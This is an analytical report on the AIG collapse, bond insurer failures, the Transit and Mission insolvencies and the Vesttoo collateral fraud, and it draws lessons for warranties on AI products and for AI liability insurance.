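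Nearly all the damage came from the $78 billion in the last row. Banks such as Goldman Sachs and Société Générale bought this protection largely to cover mortgage CDOs they had helped to create or had taken on from customers. The banks cared about the seller's financial strength. Gene Park, a managing director at the AIG unit, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that nobody wanted "disaster protection from someone who is not going to be around". Until 2005 AIG had an AAA rating, which only a handful of other private companies had. But the rating covered AIG as a whole, and it was given before anyone outside the company knew how much mortgage risk AIG had guaranteed.

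The unit became worried and decided around the end of 2005 to stop. In February 2006, an employee complained in an internal email that CDOs had become less diverse and now relied almost entirely on subprime and other risky mortgages. But the unit went ahead with deals already under negotiation. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), it closed 37 deals from September 2005 to July 2006, including one covering a CDO whose assets were 93% subprime. Some CDOs also let their managers replace old mortgages with new ones, so AIG's existing contracts came to cover the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007.

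### Why AIG held no reserve

Regulators require an insurance company to set aside a reserve for claims when it sells a policy. The commission explains that AIG Financial Products did not have to do this because its swaps were not regulated insurance contracts. The unit also made no provision for falling prices, because it expected never to pay a claim on a super-senior layer.

An insurance policy compensates a loss, but a credit default swap can pay even if the buyer never owned the bond and so lost nothing. New York's insurance department relied on this difference in 2000 when it concluded that credit default swaps were not insurance. Congress deregulated most private derivatives the same year. The legal distinction was narrow, because a bank that did own the bond could use a swap to protect itself against default just as it would use an insurance policy.

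McDonald and Paulson show how much risk the swaps added. Selling a swap on a bond exposes the seller to the same gains and losses as borrowing money to buy the bond. AIG reported $1.06 trillion of assets and $96 billion of equity, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Adding the $527 billion of debt covered by its swaps to its assets raises the ratio to about 16 to 1. Swap dealers usually try to offset their positions, but AIG had almost no offsetting positions, so it would lose money if American property prices fell.

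The commission's majority thought insurance regulation would have prevented the disaster. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes its conclusion that AIG would then have had to keep adequate reserves and could not have promised collateral or sold protection to speculators. Only the six Democratic members supported the majority's conclusions, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports, and the Republicans emphasized other causes. The majority is surely right that a reserve requirement would have made the swaps less attractive to sell, but the bond insurers' experience suggests it would not have made them safe.

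### How falling prices became a demand for cash

AIG posted no collateral when it sold the swaps, but it promised to post some if the insured CDOs lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. It could therefore owe cash long before anyone defaulted.

AIG's collateral terms varied by customer. Goldman Sachs had 44 contracts covering about $17 billion, and as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range, it owed Goldman collateral only for price falls beyond a 4% threshold. Société Générale's threshold was 8%. Royal Bank of Scotland had no threshold, so AIG owed it collateral for any fall in price.

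For a $100 million CDO tranche whose price had fallen to $80 million, a 4% threshold meant AIG owed $16 million of collateral. If a downgrade of AIG removed the threshold, it owed $20 million, even if the tranche's price had not fallen further. A downgrade therefore increased AIG's need for cash when lenders were becoming less willing to provide it.

Goldman made the first demand on July 27, 2007, for $1.8 billion, and cut it to $1.2 billion within a week. AIG disputed both figures but had no valuation model of its own to support its case. According to Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, executives at the parent company had not known that falling CDO prices could trigger collateral calls, and had not planned for them. The calls on mortgage and other multisector CDOs then grew until the rescue:

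| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On September 15, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. The collateral demands on AIG rose by $8.6 billion, of which Société Générale accounted for more than $5.5 billion. AIG could not borrow, and a group of private banks decided that its assets might not be worth enough to support the loan it needed. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion the next evening.

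Robert Lewis, AIG's chief risk officer at the time, later argued that the company had run out of cash rather than made bad promises. He told the commission that credit losses "were not actually occurring" and that prices would have been expected to recover with time (Lewis 2010). He was partly right, since a company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought most of the CDOs at 47% of face value in late 2008 and sold them about four years later, for a total return of 35% including interest and repayments. But McDonald and Paulson found that by October 2014, 59% of the securities they could trace had suffered write-downs, totaling 12% of the original value, whereas AIG had expected no losses.

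A 12% loss on $78 billion would be roughly $9 billion. This estimate is very rough, because the write-downs cover whole securities, including parts AIG had not insured, and because more losses were possible after 2014. A company with $96 billion of equity might have survived a loss of that size over several years, but the collateral clauses required AIG to post more than $30 billion at once.

The same clauses largely protected AIG's customers from its lack of capital. If AIG had gone bankrupt, they could have kept the $22.4 billion in collateral they already held, and bankruptcy law would not have made them wait. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the remaining shortfall was under 10% of equity for each of the six banks with the largest claims. They warn that the indirect damage could have been much worse, as banks sold assets to make up their losses. A person injured by a product holds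 no collateral from the manufacturer's insurer, and if that insurer failed, would have to claim against whatever assets were left.

### The life insurers' securities lending

The second drain on AIG's cash came from its American life insurers, which state regulators supervised. These insurers owned large portfolios of corporate bonds and lent some of the bonds to banks and brokers through another AIG subsidiary.

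1. A life insurer lends a bond worth $100, usually for a month.
2. The borrower hands over about $102 in cash as security.
3. AIG invests the cash and pays the borrower part of what it earns.
4. When the loan ends, the borrower returns the bond and AIG must return the cash.

Securities lending is a fairly safe way to earn a little extra if the lender keeps the cash collateral in short-term investments. AIG put most of it into mortgage securities and other long-term debt. By the end of 2007 these made up 65% of the investments, compared with 33% in a survey of other lenders. AIG had raised its own limit on them from 50% in 1999 to 75% in December 2005, just as its Financial Products unit was deciding that it had too much mortgage risk.

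Borrowers could return the bonds and take back their cash within a month, while the mortgage securities might take years to pay off. When doubts about mortgages spread in August 2007, AIG was afraid to sell the securities at a loss, so it lent out more bonds and used the new cash to repay departing borrowers. Peirce reports that the programme grew from $70 billion to $94 billion in about two months. Borrowers realized how badly AIG needed their cash and demanded better terms. By September 2008, Barclays was giving AIG only $73 in cash for every $100 of bonds.

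Departing borrowers asked AIG for $24 billion between September 12 and the end of the month, and AIG had to pay them $5.2 billion on September 15 alone. Robert Willumstad, who became AIG's chief executive that June, had feared this run more than the collateral calls because borrowers could demand their money back whatever the securities were worth.

AIG's life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending in 2008. AIG Annuity, a Texas company, began the year with $4.9 billion of capital and lost $7.1 billion. McDonald and Paulson found that eight of the 11 largest life insurers in the programme would have ended 2008 with negative capital without the money the rescue made possible. At least $58 billion of the government's assistance went to problems that securities lending had caused.

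### Did state insurance regulation work?

Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent during the crisis, argued that Financial Products had caused it and that there would have been no federal rescue without that unit. The association of state insurance commissioners described AIG's 71 state-regulated insurers as financially sound.

AIG's property and casualty insurers were strong enough for their shares to help secure the Federal Reserve's loan. On September 16, state regulators stopped the parent company from borrowing more from its insurers and demanded repayment of existing loans. That kept policyholders' money out of a company that seemed about to fail. David Merkel, an actuary who had worked at AIG, concluded from its regulatory filings that the group would probably have survived without its Financial Products unit, though he also thought some of its life and mortgage insurers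 would have become insolvent.

Dinallo may therefore be right about the cause of the rescue, but the claim that all the insurers were sound is wrong. At the end of 2007, the largest life insurers together held more than six times the capital at which a regulator may take control, and three times the level that normally triggers any action. The risk-based capital formula did not predict the trouble that followed, presumably because most of the mortgage securities had AAA ratings. The Congressional Oversight Panel, created to review the government's rescues, concluded that the need for new capital suggested some of the insurers could have had solvency problems.

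Regulators were also slow. They said they had ordered AIG to wind down the lending programme in 2007, but Peirce found that no written record of such an order existed. The Government Accountability Office found that the lead state regulator for life insurance had reviewed the programme before mid-2007 without major concerns. The programme pooled bonds from insurers in several states, which made it less clear who was responsible. As late as September 15, 2008, New York's governor tentatively approved a plan to move $20 billion of easily sold assets from the property insurers to the parent in exchange for the shares of life insurers with heavy losses.

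The claim is also misleading in calling the failed unit unregulated. AIG owned a savings bank with about 0.14% of the group's assets, which gave the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, authority over the whole group, including Financial Products. The agency briefly reviewed the swaps in 2007 and planned a proper examination for 2008. It had the power to act but too few examiners, and it left supervision of the insurance companies to the states.

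Peirce goes further and concludes that regulators will always miss such dangers and that the government should have let AIG fail. Her evidence supports only part of this. Regulators did miss the danger, but they would not have needed much foresight to require securities lenders to keep most of their cash collateral in short-term investments. If AIG had failed, its life insurance policyholders would have depended on state guaranty funds, and Peirce accepts that those funds would probably have had to absorb large losses.

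### The bond insurers and ACA

A bond insurer promises to make a bond's payments if the issuer does not. The business began with the bonds of American cities and states, which rarely default. The best-known insurers were MBIA and Ambac. Regulators confined bond insurers to this one line of business, so they could not also run an aircraft leasing company or a large securities lending programme, as AIG did.

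Bond insurers used affiliated shell companies to get around the difference between swaps and insurance. The shell sold the swap to a bank, and the insurer issued a policy guaranteeing the shell's payments. State regulators allowed this, so the bond insurers sold much the same protection as AIG but under insurance law.

New York law, which governed several of the largest bond insurers, added two main safeguards. It limited how much an insurer could guarantee for any single issuer or pool, relative to the insurer's capital. It also required a contingency reserve, which the insurer built up from premiums over many years and could not normally spend on anything else.

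The limit on single risks did not stop an insurer from guaranteeing many securities exposed to the same risk. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of capital and a limit of $500 million per CDO could guarantee 40 CDOs for a total of $20 billion. If all 40 hold subprime mortgages and each loses 10%, the insurer owes $2 billion, twice its capital.

The contingency reserve had a different weakness. It grew with premiums, which were tiny on AAA-rated debt because nobody expected claims. A city's bonds might run for 30 years, which gave the reserve time to grow, but mortgage CDOs began causing losses within two or three years of the boom, before much had built up.

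ACA Financial Guaranty shows how thin the capital behind such guarantees could be. The Bond Buyer describes it as the only bond insurer to build its business on a single-A rating, several steps below the AAA of its bigger rivals. The magazine CFO reports that ACA's portfolio of credit swaps totaled $69.1 billion in September 2007. Standard & Poor's put ACA's capital cushion at about $650 million and found that losses in a stress test would exceed it by nearly $2.2 billion, according to an extract on the finance blog Calculated Risk (2007). ACA's lead regulator was in Maryland, so its failure does not directly test New York's rules.

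ACA therefore had less than $1 of capital for every $100 of debt it had promised to cover, so losses of 1% would have wiped it out. The stress test implied losses of about 4%. A contingency reserve would have helped very little. If ACA earned 0.1% a year on its swaps (an invented but plausible fee) and put half of that into a reserve, it would have saved about $35 million a year and needed more than 80 years to cover the losses in the stress test.

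Insurance regulation did not protect ACA from collateral calls either. The commission contrasts AIG with bond insurers, which could not pay until actual losses occurred. But Calculated Risk (2007) quotes a quarterly filing showing that ACA's swap contracts required it to post collateral if its rating fell below A-. ACA's treasurer confirmed that a downgrade would make the company insolvent. On December 19, 2007, Standard & Poor's cut ACA's rating from A to CCC, deep into junk.

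ACA's customers agreed the same day to give up their right to collateral for a month, and later extended the arrangement. They had little to gain by insisting on collateral, since ACA could not pay. In August 2008 ACA cancelled $65 billion of swaps, and its customers received a 95% interest in what was left of the insurance company (Calculated Risk, *ACA*, 2008). The customers bore the mortgage losses themselves. Merrill Lynch had already written down $1.9 billion of securities because of ACA's troubles.

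Large banks' reliance on ACA is puzzling, because they could read its accounts and were risking their own money. One likely explanation is that a swap from a rated insurer let a bank report a mortgage position as hedged, so the swap was useful before any loss occurred, even if it would be useless afterward. The bank was in much the same position as a firm that buys liability insurance only to satisfy a customer.

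AIG's customers were better protected than ACA's because they had collateral and eventually government support, even though ACA was the regulated insurer. The better argument for regulating bond insurers as specialists is that it kept their failures separate from other businesses. A city whose bonds ACA had guaranteed at least didn't have to compete with millions of life insurance policyholders for ACA's money.

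### What AIG told investors and supervisors

Investors could not have worked out AIG's position from its accounts before 2007. Accounting rules kept the debt covered by its swaps off its balance sheet. Its 2006 annual report disclosed that AIG had sold $483.6 billion of credit default swaps, but not what they covered. McDonald and Paulson found that "super senior" appears four times in that report and 114 times in the next one, and that mentions of "CDO" rise from two to 93.

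AIG first told the public about its swaps on mixed CDOs in an earnings call on August 9, 2007, thirteen days after Goldman first demanded collateral. In a presentation that month, it described its insurers' mortgage investments as "reasonably well positioned" to withstand even a severe housing downturn. AIG reported an $11.5 billion loss on its swaps for 2007, almost all of it in the last quarter. Its auditors found a material weakness in how it valued the swaps.

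At a meeting in November 2007, AIG's auditors pointed out that some divisions had been cutting their subprime exposure while others were increasing theirs, which suggested that nobody was evaluating the risk across the company. Kevin McGinn, the chief credit officer, later said he had regularly warned every division about housing and that some "simply chose not to listen".

State regulators knew that the securities lending programme existed, and New York had approved one insurer's participation. But the rules did not explicitly require AIG to give details of how it invested the cash, and it did not. The Texas regulator raised the matter with AIG in October 2007, after joining an examination that had begun in December 2006. By then AIG could no longer sell the securities without large losses.

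Better disclosure alone might not have saved AIG, because bad news could have started the run earlier. Disclosure would have been most useful in 2004 or 2005, when the unit was still selling protection and its customers could have asked how much it had already sold.

### Dodd-Frank and supervision of the whole group

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires dealers to report swaps to central databases. Regulators can use these to add up one seller's promises. Standardized swaps generally have to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. Peirce objects that the clearing requirement would not have helped with AIG, whose swaps on mixed CDOs were far too specialized to clear.

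That is a fair criticism of clearing but not of the law as a whole, because regulators also wrote collateral rules for swaps that do not go through a clearing house. These rules require daily payments as prices move, whatever the firm's credit rating. Many of them also require initial margin, which is collateral that a firm posts before any price has moved. Under the standard international schedule, initial margin is 2% to 10% of the debt covered, depending on the length of the contract. AIG would have had to post between about $1.6 billion and $7.8 billion at the start on its $78 billion of swaps, which would have made the business much less attractive.

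Daily payments force a seller to find cash in a falling market, but they also stop losses from building up unnoticed. McDonald and Paulson point out that when AIG owed collateral it did not yet have to pay, its customers were in effect lending it money. If the payments had started with the first small fall in prices, someone in AIG's head office would have noticed.

Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. In 2013 a council of federal regulators designated AIG as important to the whole financial system, which put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council removed the designation in 2017, after AIG had shrunk. State insurance regulators now collect details of how insurers invest cash from securities lending, and have developed a way to calculate capital for a whole insurance group. Both changes address failures at AIG, but they would not necessarily reveal that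 dozens of separate contracts depend on the same underlying risk.

Dodd-Frank barred states from regulating swaps, including credit default swaps, as insurance and put federal derivatives regulators in charge of them. Those regulators then had to distinguish swaps from insurance. Their 2012 rules generally treat a contract as insurance if a regulated insurer provides it and the buyer must have something to lose, must prove the loss, and can recover no more than that loss.

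### When a promise about AI counts as insurance

A company can take on insurance risk from AI without selling an insurance policy or a swap, as developers do when they indemnify customers against copyright claims. It can also take on this risk by offering a performance warranty, which pays if an AI system makes too many errors. Munich Re must hold capital against its AI performance guarantees because it is a regulated reinsurer, but a software company that makes the same promise about its own product usually does not have to.

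American law has a sensible reason for this. A manufacturer that guarantees its own toaster is promising that it made the toaster properly, and regulators would achieve little by requiring it to hold as much capital as an insurer. Courts and regulators therefore tend to ask whether the seller controls the risk, and whether the promise is a minor part of the sale or the main thing the customer is paying for, though the answers vary by state.

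AI products fit this distinction badly. A start-up that warrants the accuracy of a medical chatbot may have built it on another company's model, which it cannot inspect or stop from changing. If the developer releases a new version that makes more mistakes, the warranty covers a greater risk than the start-up priced. AIG had the same problem when CDO managers replaced old mortgages with new ones.

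Suppose the start-up charges 2,000 clinics an extra $2,000 a year each for a warranty of up to $1 million per clinic. It collects $4 million a year and has promised up to $2 billion. Because it isn't required to hold reserves as an insurer is, it may be able to treat most of the $4 million as revenue and spend it. If a faulty update leads a tenth of the clinics to claim the full amount, the start-up owes $200 million.

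The warranty could also pay a fixed amount whenever the chatbot's score on a test falls below 95%, whether or not a clinic has lost anything. That would make it look less like insurance and more like a swap, though it might meet neither definition. This can happen without anyone evading the law, because the start-up may believe its product is reliable, just as AIG believed that super-senior tranches would never lose money.

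AI warranties do not normally let customers demand collateral when the seller's finances weaken, so a seller is unlikely to fail as suddenly as AIG did. Its customers would more likely end up like ACA's, with a valid claim on a company that has almost nothing. Regulators could reduce that danger without treating every warranty as insurance. Once the total a seller has promised exceeds some multiple of its capital, they could require it to report that total and to insure the excess with a carrier that can pay.

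## Underwriting agents and borrowed licences: Mission, Transit and Vesttoo

AIG's customers were fairly safe because they held collateral. American regulators also rely on collateral when a carrier lends its licence to an agent and passes the risk to a reinsurer abroad. Many specialist AI insurers use some version of this structure. Heavy use of agents and reinsurers helped cause the two largest American property and liability insurance failures of the 1980s, and regulators then tightened the rules. Those rules were tested in 2023, when billions of dollars of collateral turned out to be fraudulent. Several carriers lost money, but their policyholders apparently did not.

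### How an agent profits from underpricing

An agent paid by commission on premiums gets its money when it sells a policy, but the carrier may not learn for years whether the price was high enough to cover the claims.

Suppose an agency sells 1,000 liability policies a year at $10,000 each and keeps a quarter of the premium. Each policy costs the carrier $6,500 in expected claims and $1,000 in expenses, so the carrier breaks even. The agency then cuts its price to $7,000 and doubles its sales.

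| Per year | Price of $10,000 | Price of $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $10 million | $14 million |
| Agency's commission | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Carrier's expenses | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected claims | $6.5 million | $13 million |
| Carrier's result | $0 | Loss of $4.5 million |

If the losses take five years to show up, the agency will have earned an extra $5 million and the carrier will have lost $22.5 million. The agency may sincerely believe that it picks safer customers than its rivals do, and nothing in the first few years will prove it wrong.

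A fronting carrier has less reason to stop this than a carrier that keeps the risk, because it also earns fees on volume. Suppose the reinsurer pays the fronting carrier 5% of the premium the carrier passes on. If the carrier keeps 10% of the risk, the price cut brings it $180,000 more in fees but costs it $450,000 in losses, so it should object. If it keeps only 2%, it gains $196,000 in fees and loses $90,000, so it is better off letting the agency underprice, as long as the reinsurer can pay.

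### Transit and Mission

Transit Casualty mostly insured commercial vehicles until the late 1970s. It then moved into large liability policies for businesses, which it sold through managing general agents and about 1,000 subagents. Wolf (1989) described the results in *Property and Casualty Insurance*, testimony by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) to a House subcommittee investigating insurance failures. The subcommittee had warned that letting an agent write policies, settle claims and arrange reinsurance could be "exceedingly dangerous", especially when the agent earned commission on volume.

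Transit's premiums, including those it took in as a reinsurer, rose 182% between 1979 and 1984. Consumer prices rose about 43% over the same period, so its business roughly doubled in real terms. Its managers apparently knew little about the new lines. They used a fixed formula to set reserves for claims not yet reported, and they never changed it even as the policies became riskier.

Transit also lost track of what its agents were doing, and it had no central register of policies. According to its receiver, the official who took over the failed company, managers had no reasonable idea by the end of 1983 how many policies the agents had issued or how much premium they had collected. Transit's accounts listed 450 reinsurers, but it had done business with about 1,700.

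Transit still owed every claim in full, even if its reinsurers didn't pay. Many of the reinsurers its agents had chosen were financially weak. Others refused to pay because they thought Transit and its agents had sold the policies carelessly. Transit became insolvent in December 1985.

The failure of Mission Insurance in 1987 is less clear evidence against underwriting agents. The company had specialized in workers' compensation, but from 1983 it expanded into other business insurance in which it had little experience. Its premiums rose 63% from 1979 to 1984, but only about 14% after inflation, so fast growth alone would not have flagged it as a risk. Mission's receiver put much of the blame on badly managed reinsurance. Examiners found that the company had lost control of its reinsurance accounts, set aside too little for claims, and paid $13 million in dividends in 1984 despite an operating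 loss of $88 million.

Mission's losses also hurt its reinsurers and helped to bring down one of them, Integrity Insurance, whose failure was then the third largest in the industry. Losses on the Mission policies that Integrity had reinsured made up about 13% of its deficit.

In February 1990 the subcommittee, chaired by John Dingell, published its findings as *Failed Promises*. The report blamed poor management and fraud, combined with ineffective state regulation, according to *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, and Insurance Solvency Regulation*.

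Regulators had been slow. Examiners visited both companies every three years, and on their first visits of the decade they found nothing they considered serious. Transit's next examination covered the three years to the end of 1983, but the examiners did not issue their report until April 1985, about six months before the state took control. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* found that 35 states did not require an independent accountant to check insurers' annual accounts. The list of reinsurers in Transit's accounts left out almost three-quarters of them.

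### Who paid for the failures

Liquidators put the eventual losses at about $2 billion for Transit and $1.5 billion for Mission. Wolf reported that by the end of 1987, state guaranty funds had charged other insurers $233 million for Transit and $221 million for Mission. Those sums were about 12% and 15% of the estimated losses. More charges were likely, but guaranty funds cap what they pay on each claim and generally do not cover a failed insurer's debts to other insurers. Much of the rest therefore had to come from the two companies' remaining assets and their reinsurers, or fall on the people and businesses the two companies owed.

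Many states let the insurers that paid into the guaranty funds pass on the cost by raising their prices or deducting the payments from their taxes. As GAO later pointed out, a liquidation therefore costs other companies' policyholders or the state. Buyers who had chosen sound insurers helped pay for those who had bought cheap cover from Transit.

Transit's receivership became the second-longest in Missouri's history. St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Finally* reports that people blamed the delay on trouble collecting from more than 1,000 reinsurers and on old asbestos and pollution claims. The receiver alone earned $14 million between 1987 and 2001. Even an injured person who is eventually paid in full may have to wait 15 years for the money.

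### The rules that followed

State regulators had a strong motive to act because Congress was considering taking over solvency regulation from them. They worked through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has no legal authority of its own but drafts model laws for states to adopt. Four changes addressed weaknesses that Mission and Transit had exposed.

In 1990 the NAIC began accrediting state insurance departments that had adequate laws, staff and examination procedures. Other states could refuse to rely on an unaccredited department's examinations, which gave legislatures a reason to pass the NAIC's model laws and pay for more examiners. Every state's department is now accredited.

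**Agents.** The model law on managing general agents requires a written contract that limits what the agent may sell and how much. The carrier must inspect the agent's underwriting and claims work on site at least twice a year. The agent generally cannot commit the carrier to reinsurance contracts, which Transit's agents had done. If the agent shares in the profits and also controls claims or reserves, the carrier must withhold the agent's share for five years on liability business. In a March 1990 debate on Nebraska's version, a senator cited *Failed Promises* as one reason the state's insurance director was "quite adamant" about passing it that year (Nebraska Legislature, 1990). The law does not limit ordinary commission on premiums, so the incentive in the example above remains.

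States had mostly required a fixed minimum amount of capital, often a few million dollars or less, regardless of how much business an insurer wrote. From 1994, property and liability insurers instead had to calculate a requirement from their own risks, using a formula known as risk-based capital. The formula gives each type of risk a charge, squares the charges, adds them up and takes the square root, because it assumes that the risks will not all cause losses at once. It adds the risk from affiliated insurers separately. Insurers that grow unusually fast have to hold more capital.

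A hypothetical carrier has charges of $6 million for investments, $24 million for reserves and $15 million for new business. Its required capital is √(6² + 24² + 15²), or about $28.9 million. If reinsurers also owed it $100 million, the original formula would charge 10% of that, or $10 million, adding half to the reserve charge and keeping half separate. The requirement would become √(6² + 5² + 29² + 15²), or about $33.6 million. Relying on reinsurers for $100 million would therefore raise the carrier's required capital by less than $5 million. Later versions vary the charge with the reinsurer's rating, but the formula still depends heavily on reinsurers being able to pay.

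**Credit for reinsurance.** That made the rules on reinsurers especially important. If a reinsurer has no American licence and does not meet comparable standards, a carrier can generally claim credit only up to the collateral it holds, which may be cash, assets in a trust, or a letter of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the carrier asks, whether or not the reinsurer agrees. American regulators must accept the bank, and the letter must renew automatically unless the bank gives notice.

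In principle, this rule solves the problem that destroyed Transit, because a carrier no longer has to collect from 1,700 reinsurers if a bank will pay at once. But someone has to check that the bank has promised to pay.

### How Vesttoo's deals worked

Vesttoo, an Israeli start-up founded in 2018, arranged reinsurance backed by outside investors. Most of its deals concerned ordinary risks such as car and home insurance, and it advertised its use of AI to model them. Vesttoo's *Debtors' First Interim Report* (2023), which its lawyers filed in an American bankruptcy court, and a New York ruling by Masley (2026), in *White Rock Ins. (SAC) Ltd. v China Constr. Bank Corp*, describe the usual structure:

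1. An American carrier passed part of its risk and premium to White Rock, a Bermuda company that belongs to the broker Aon.
2. White Rock put the deal in a segregated account, or cell. Bermuda law keeps each cell's assets and debts apart from those of the others.
3. A partnership run by Vesttoo bought the shares in the cell, with an outside investor as a partner.
4. The investor supplied a letter of credit for the carrier's benefit instead of paying cash into the cell.
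5. White Rock released premium from the cell to its owners, as long as it had no reason to think the cell was insolvent.
6. If claims exceeded the money in the cell, the carrier could draw on the letter.

Segregated accounts have a legitimate purpose, which is to let an investor back car insurance in Texas without being exposed to someone else's hurricane losses. But a carrier whose cell is empty cannot collect from other cells, so it depends entirely on the collateral in its own.

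The carrier could not draw on a false letter when it needed the money, and until then the letter made the cell look solvent enough to release its cash. White Rock alleges that its cells released about $140 million of premiums because of the false letters.

Vesttoo completed 65 deals from 2020, with $3.9 billion of promised collateral. A single investor, Yu Po, accounted for $3.1 billion of it. The collateral included letters of credit in the names of China Construction Bank ($2.81 billion), Standard Chartered ($362.5 million) and Santander ($186 million). The banks said the vast majority of the letters were fraudulent.

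These sums are the maximum payable under the letters, not actual losses. They help explain why Vesttoo could offer reinsurance so cheaply. A bank that issues a real letter for $300 million charges for the risk and usually requires security from its customer. A reinsurer using forged letters avoids both, so it can undercut one with real collateral, just as a weak liability carrier can undercut a strong one.

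### How the false letters got through

Vesttoo's report blames a small group that included two of its founders, three employees who worked as "finders" of investors, people connected to Yu Po, and employees of two banks. The new management that produced the report wanted to save the business and sue the banks, so it had a motive to treat most of Vesttoo as a victim. The two founders were contesting their dismissal in Israel when the report appeared. But the rating agency AM Best also concluded from the bankruptcy documents that fraud was central to the affair.

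Some counterparties did check. In April 2022 an auditor for one of them asked to confirm a letter from Santander. According to Vesttoo's investigators, Vesttoo's chief executive invented a Santander employee called Alex Garcia, bought a Madrid telephone number and had the calls forwarded to his own mobile phone. A few months later someone at the same counterparty reported that he "was able to get in touch with Alex". The check failed because the auditor relied on contact details from Vesttoo. Calling Santander's main switchboard might have ended the scheme more than a year earlier.

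Checking with China Construction Bank was harder because an employee there apparently helped. He sent letters from a real bank email address, confirmed them to auditors and met Vesttoo's staff in the bank's Hong Kong office. The letters named the New York branch as the issuer, which made them more useful under American rules, but there was substantial evidence that they came from China. When a Vesttoo executive asked whether the signatories had authority to sign for the New York branch, she was told to stop contacting the bank directly.

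Yu Po also looked suspicious. Background reports in December 2021 and April 2022 found little trace of the firm, which supposedly had $3 billion to invest. Vesttoo's chief financial officer called the matter "existential for us". Vesttoo still kept doing business with Yu Po, which backed nearly four-fifths of Vesttoo's collateral.

The scheme was discovered in July 2023 when people contacted the banks directly. Vesttoo says the news became public after Santander denied knowledge of a letter that a company had presented. In White Rock's account, which Masley summarizes, a carrier took a letter to China Construction Bank's New York branch to verify it and demand payment, and the bank said a few days later that it had never issued it. Both accounts may be true. In neither did a regulator, an auditor or a rating agency make the discovery, and AM Best announced its review of collateral at fronting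 carriers only after the press reports.

### What carriers and policyholders lost

Homeowners of America, a Texas carrier, held a $300 million letter of credit that proved worthless. Its parent, Porch Group, recorded a $48.2 million charge on the reinsurance contract, according to Coverager's *HOA placed under temporary regulatory supervision*. The charge was about a sixth of the letter's face value. The Texas regulator placed the carrier under supervision, but it kept paying claims and selling policies, according to Porch Group's announcement at the time.

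Porch then put in $57 million in return for the carrier's legal claims over the fraud and a $49 million surplus note, a type of loan that insurers can count as capital because they need the regulator's permission to repay it. Porch Group (2023) reported on November 2 that Texas had lifted the supervision, less than four months after the first news of the fraud. By comparison, Transit's examiners needed more than a year just to report on 1983. Texas had an easier job, though, because the newspapers had already found the problem. It also could not have forced Porch to rescue its subsidiary.

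Clear Blue, a fronting carrier, is closer to the structure that an AI agency might use. AM Best put its rating under review on July 25, 2023. Over the next few months, Clear Blue persuaded new or existing reinsurers to take over and fully collateralize the programmes still selling policies. It wrote off $10.7 million on older programmes and raised $25 million of capital, $15 million of which its holding company borrowed. AM Best kept Clear Blue's rating at A- and said the company had introduced stricter procedures for confirming letters of credit.

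It made a big difference that Clear Blue still held premiums on the older programmes, which it could use to pay claims. Suppose a carrier with $40 million of capital has reinsured policies that will produce $100 million of claims, and the reinsurer's letter of credit is worthless. If the carrier has kept $70 million of the reinsurer's premium, it is $30 million short and survives because its capital covers the gap. If it has sent all the premium to the reinsurer, it is $100 million short and fails.

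None of this suggests that policyholders went unpaid. Their contracts were with the carriers, not Vesttoo, and the carriers could absorb the losses. In that respect, the reforms worked better than might have been expected. Credit for reinsurance failed because regulators and carriers accepted false collateral, but capital, cash and quick supervision limited the damage.

An AI liability carrier might find it much harder to recover. Most home and car insurance claims arrive soon, so a carrier can estimate what it owes and a new reinsurer can price the rest. Clear Blue could not replace the extra collateral on its older programmes, so it was exposed if their claims were worse than expected. A liability carrier might have five or six years of old policies exposed in the same way. If its letters of credit proved false just after a fault in a widely used model, no reinsurer would take over those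 policies at a price the carrier could afford.

The carriers and other creditors will recover little from Vesttoo itself. ABI's *Vesttoo Creditors Claims Reach $4.8 Billion* puts the money available for unsecured creditors at $77 million to $88 million, plus perhaps $6 million to $48 million from lawsuits. At most, that is under 3% of the amount claimed, though some of the claims may overlap or include collateral that nobody would have needed.

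The lawsuits are mostly about who should have noticed the fraud. The Royal Gazette reports that Vesttoo's liquidating trustee accuses Aon's Bermuda companies of failing to verify the letters of credit and ignoring warning signs. Clear Blue's suit against Aon has ended, and so has Porch's against the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Artemis, a trade publication, suspects that the parties settled.

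White Rock is also suing China Construction Bank. The bank argued that any loss had fallen on the carriers, not the cells. In April 2026 Masley let most of the case proceed. She held that the bank could be liable if it had made its employee appear to have authority to issue letters, even if he had acted only for himself. She rejected White Rock's other theory, that he had been advancing the bank's business. At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the bank may still win. If White Rock wins, carriers that rely on letters of credit will have a better chance of recovering from a bank whose staff deceive them.

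Genuine letters of credit can also cause trouble. Atkins (2026), in *US court rulings cast doubt on 'evergreen' standby letters of credit*, reports that recent decisions have made American banks and their customers nervous about letters that renew automatically, the kind that reinsurance rules require. Cash in the carrier's own account avoids both problems, but it costs the reinsurer more because the reinsurer can't invest that money as it likes.

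### The case for agencies

Wolf said that carriers commonly used agents and that the practice was not necessarily harmful if the carrier had adequate controls. His comparison of Transit and Mission with 26 failed savings banks supports him. The savings banks shared 10 of the 11 characteristics that the subcommittee had noted at the insurers, including reckless growth, poor records and inadequate reserves. The only one they lacked was managing general agents, so companies can evidently fail in much the same way without them.

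Agencies also offer specialist knowledge, but a carrier that lacks this knowledge will find it hard to supervise its agency. Transit's managers delegated the underwriting of large liability policies that they did not understand, so they could not tell that their agents were underpricing the policies.

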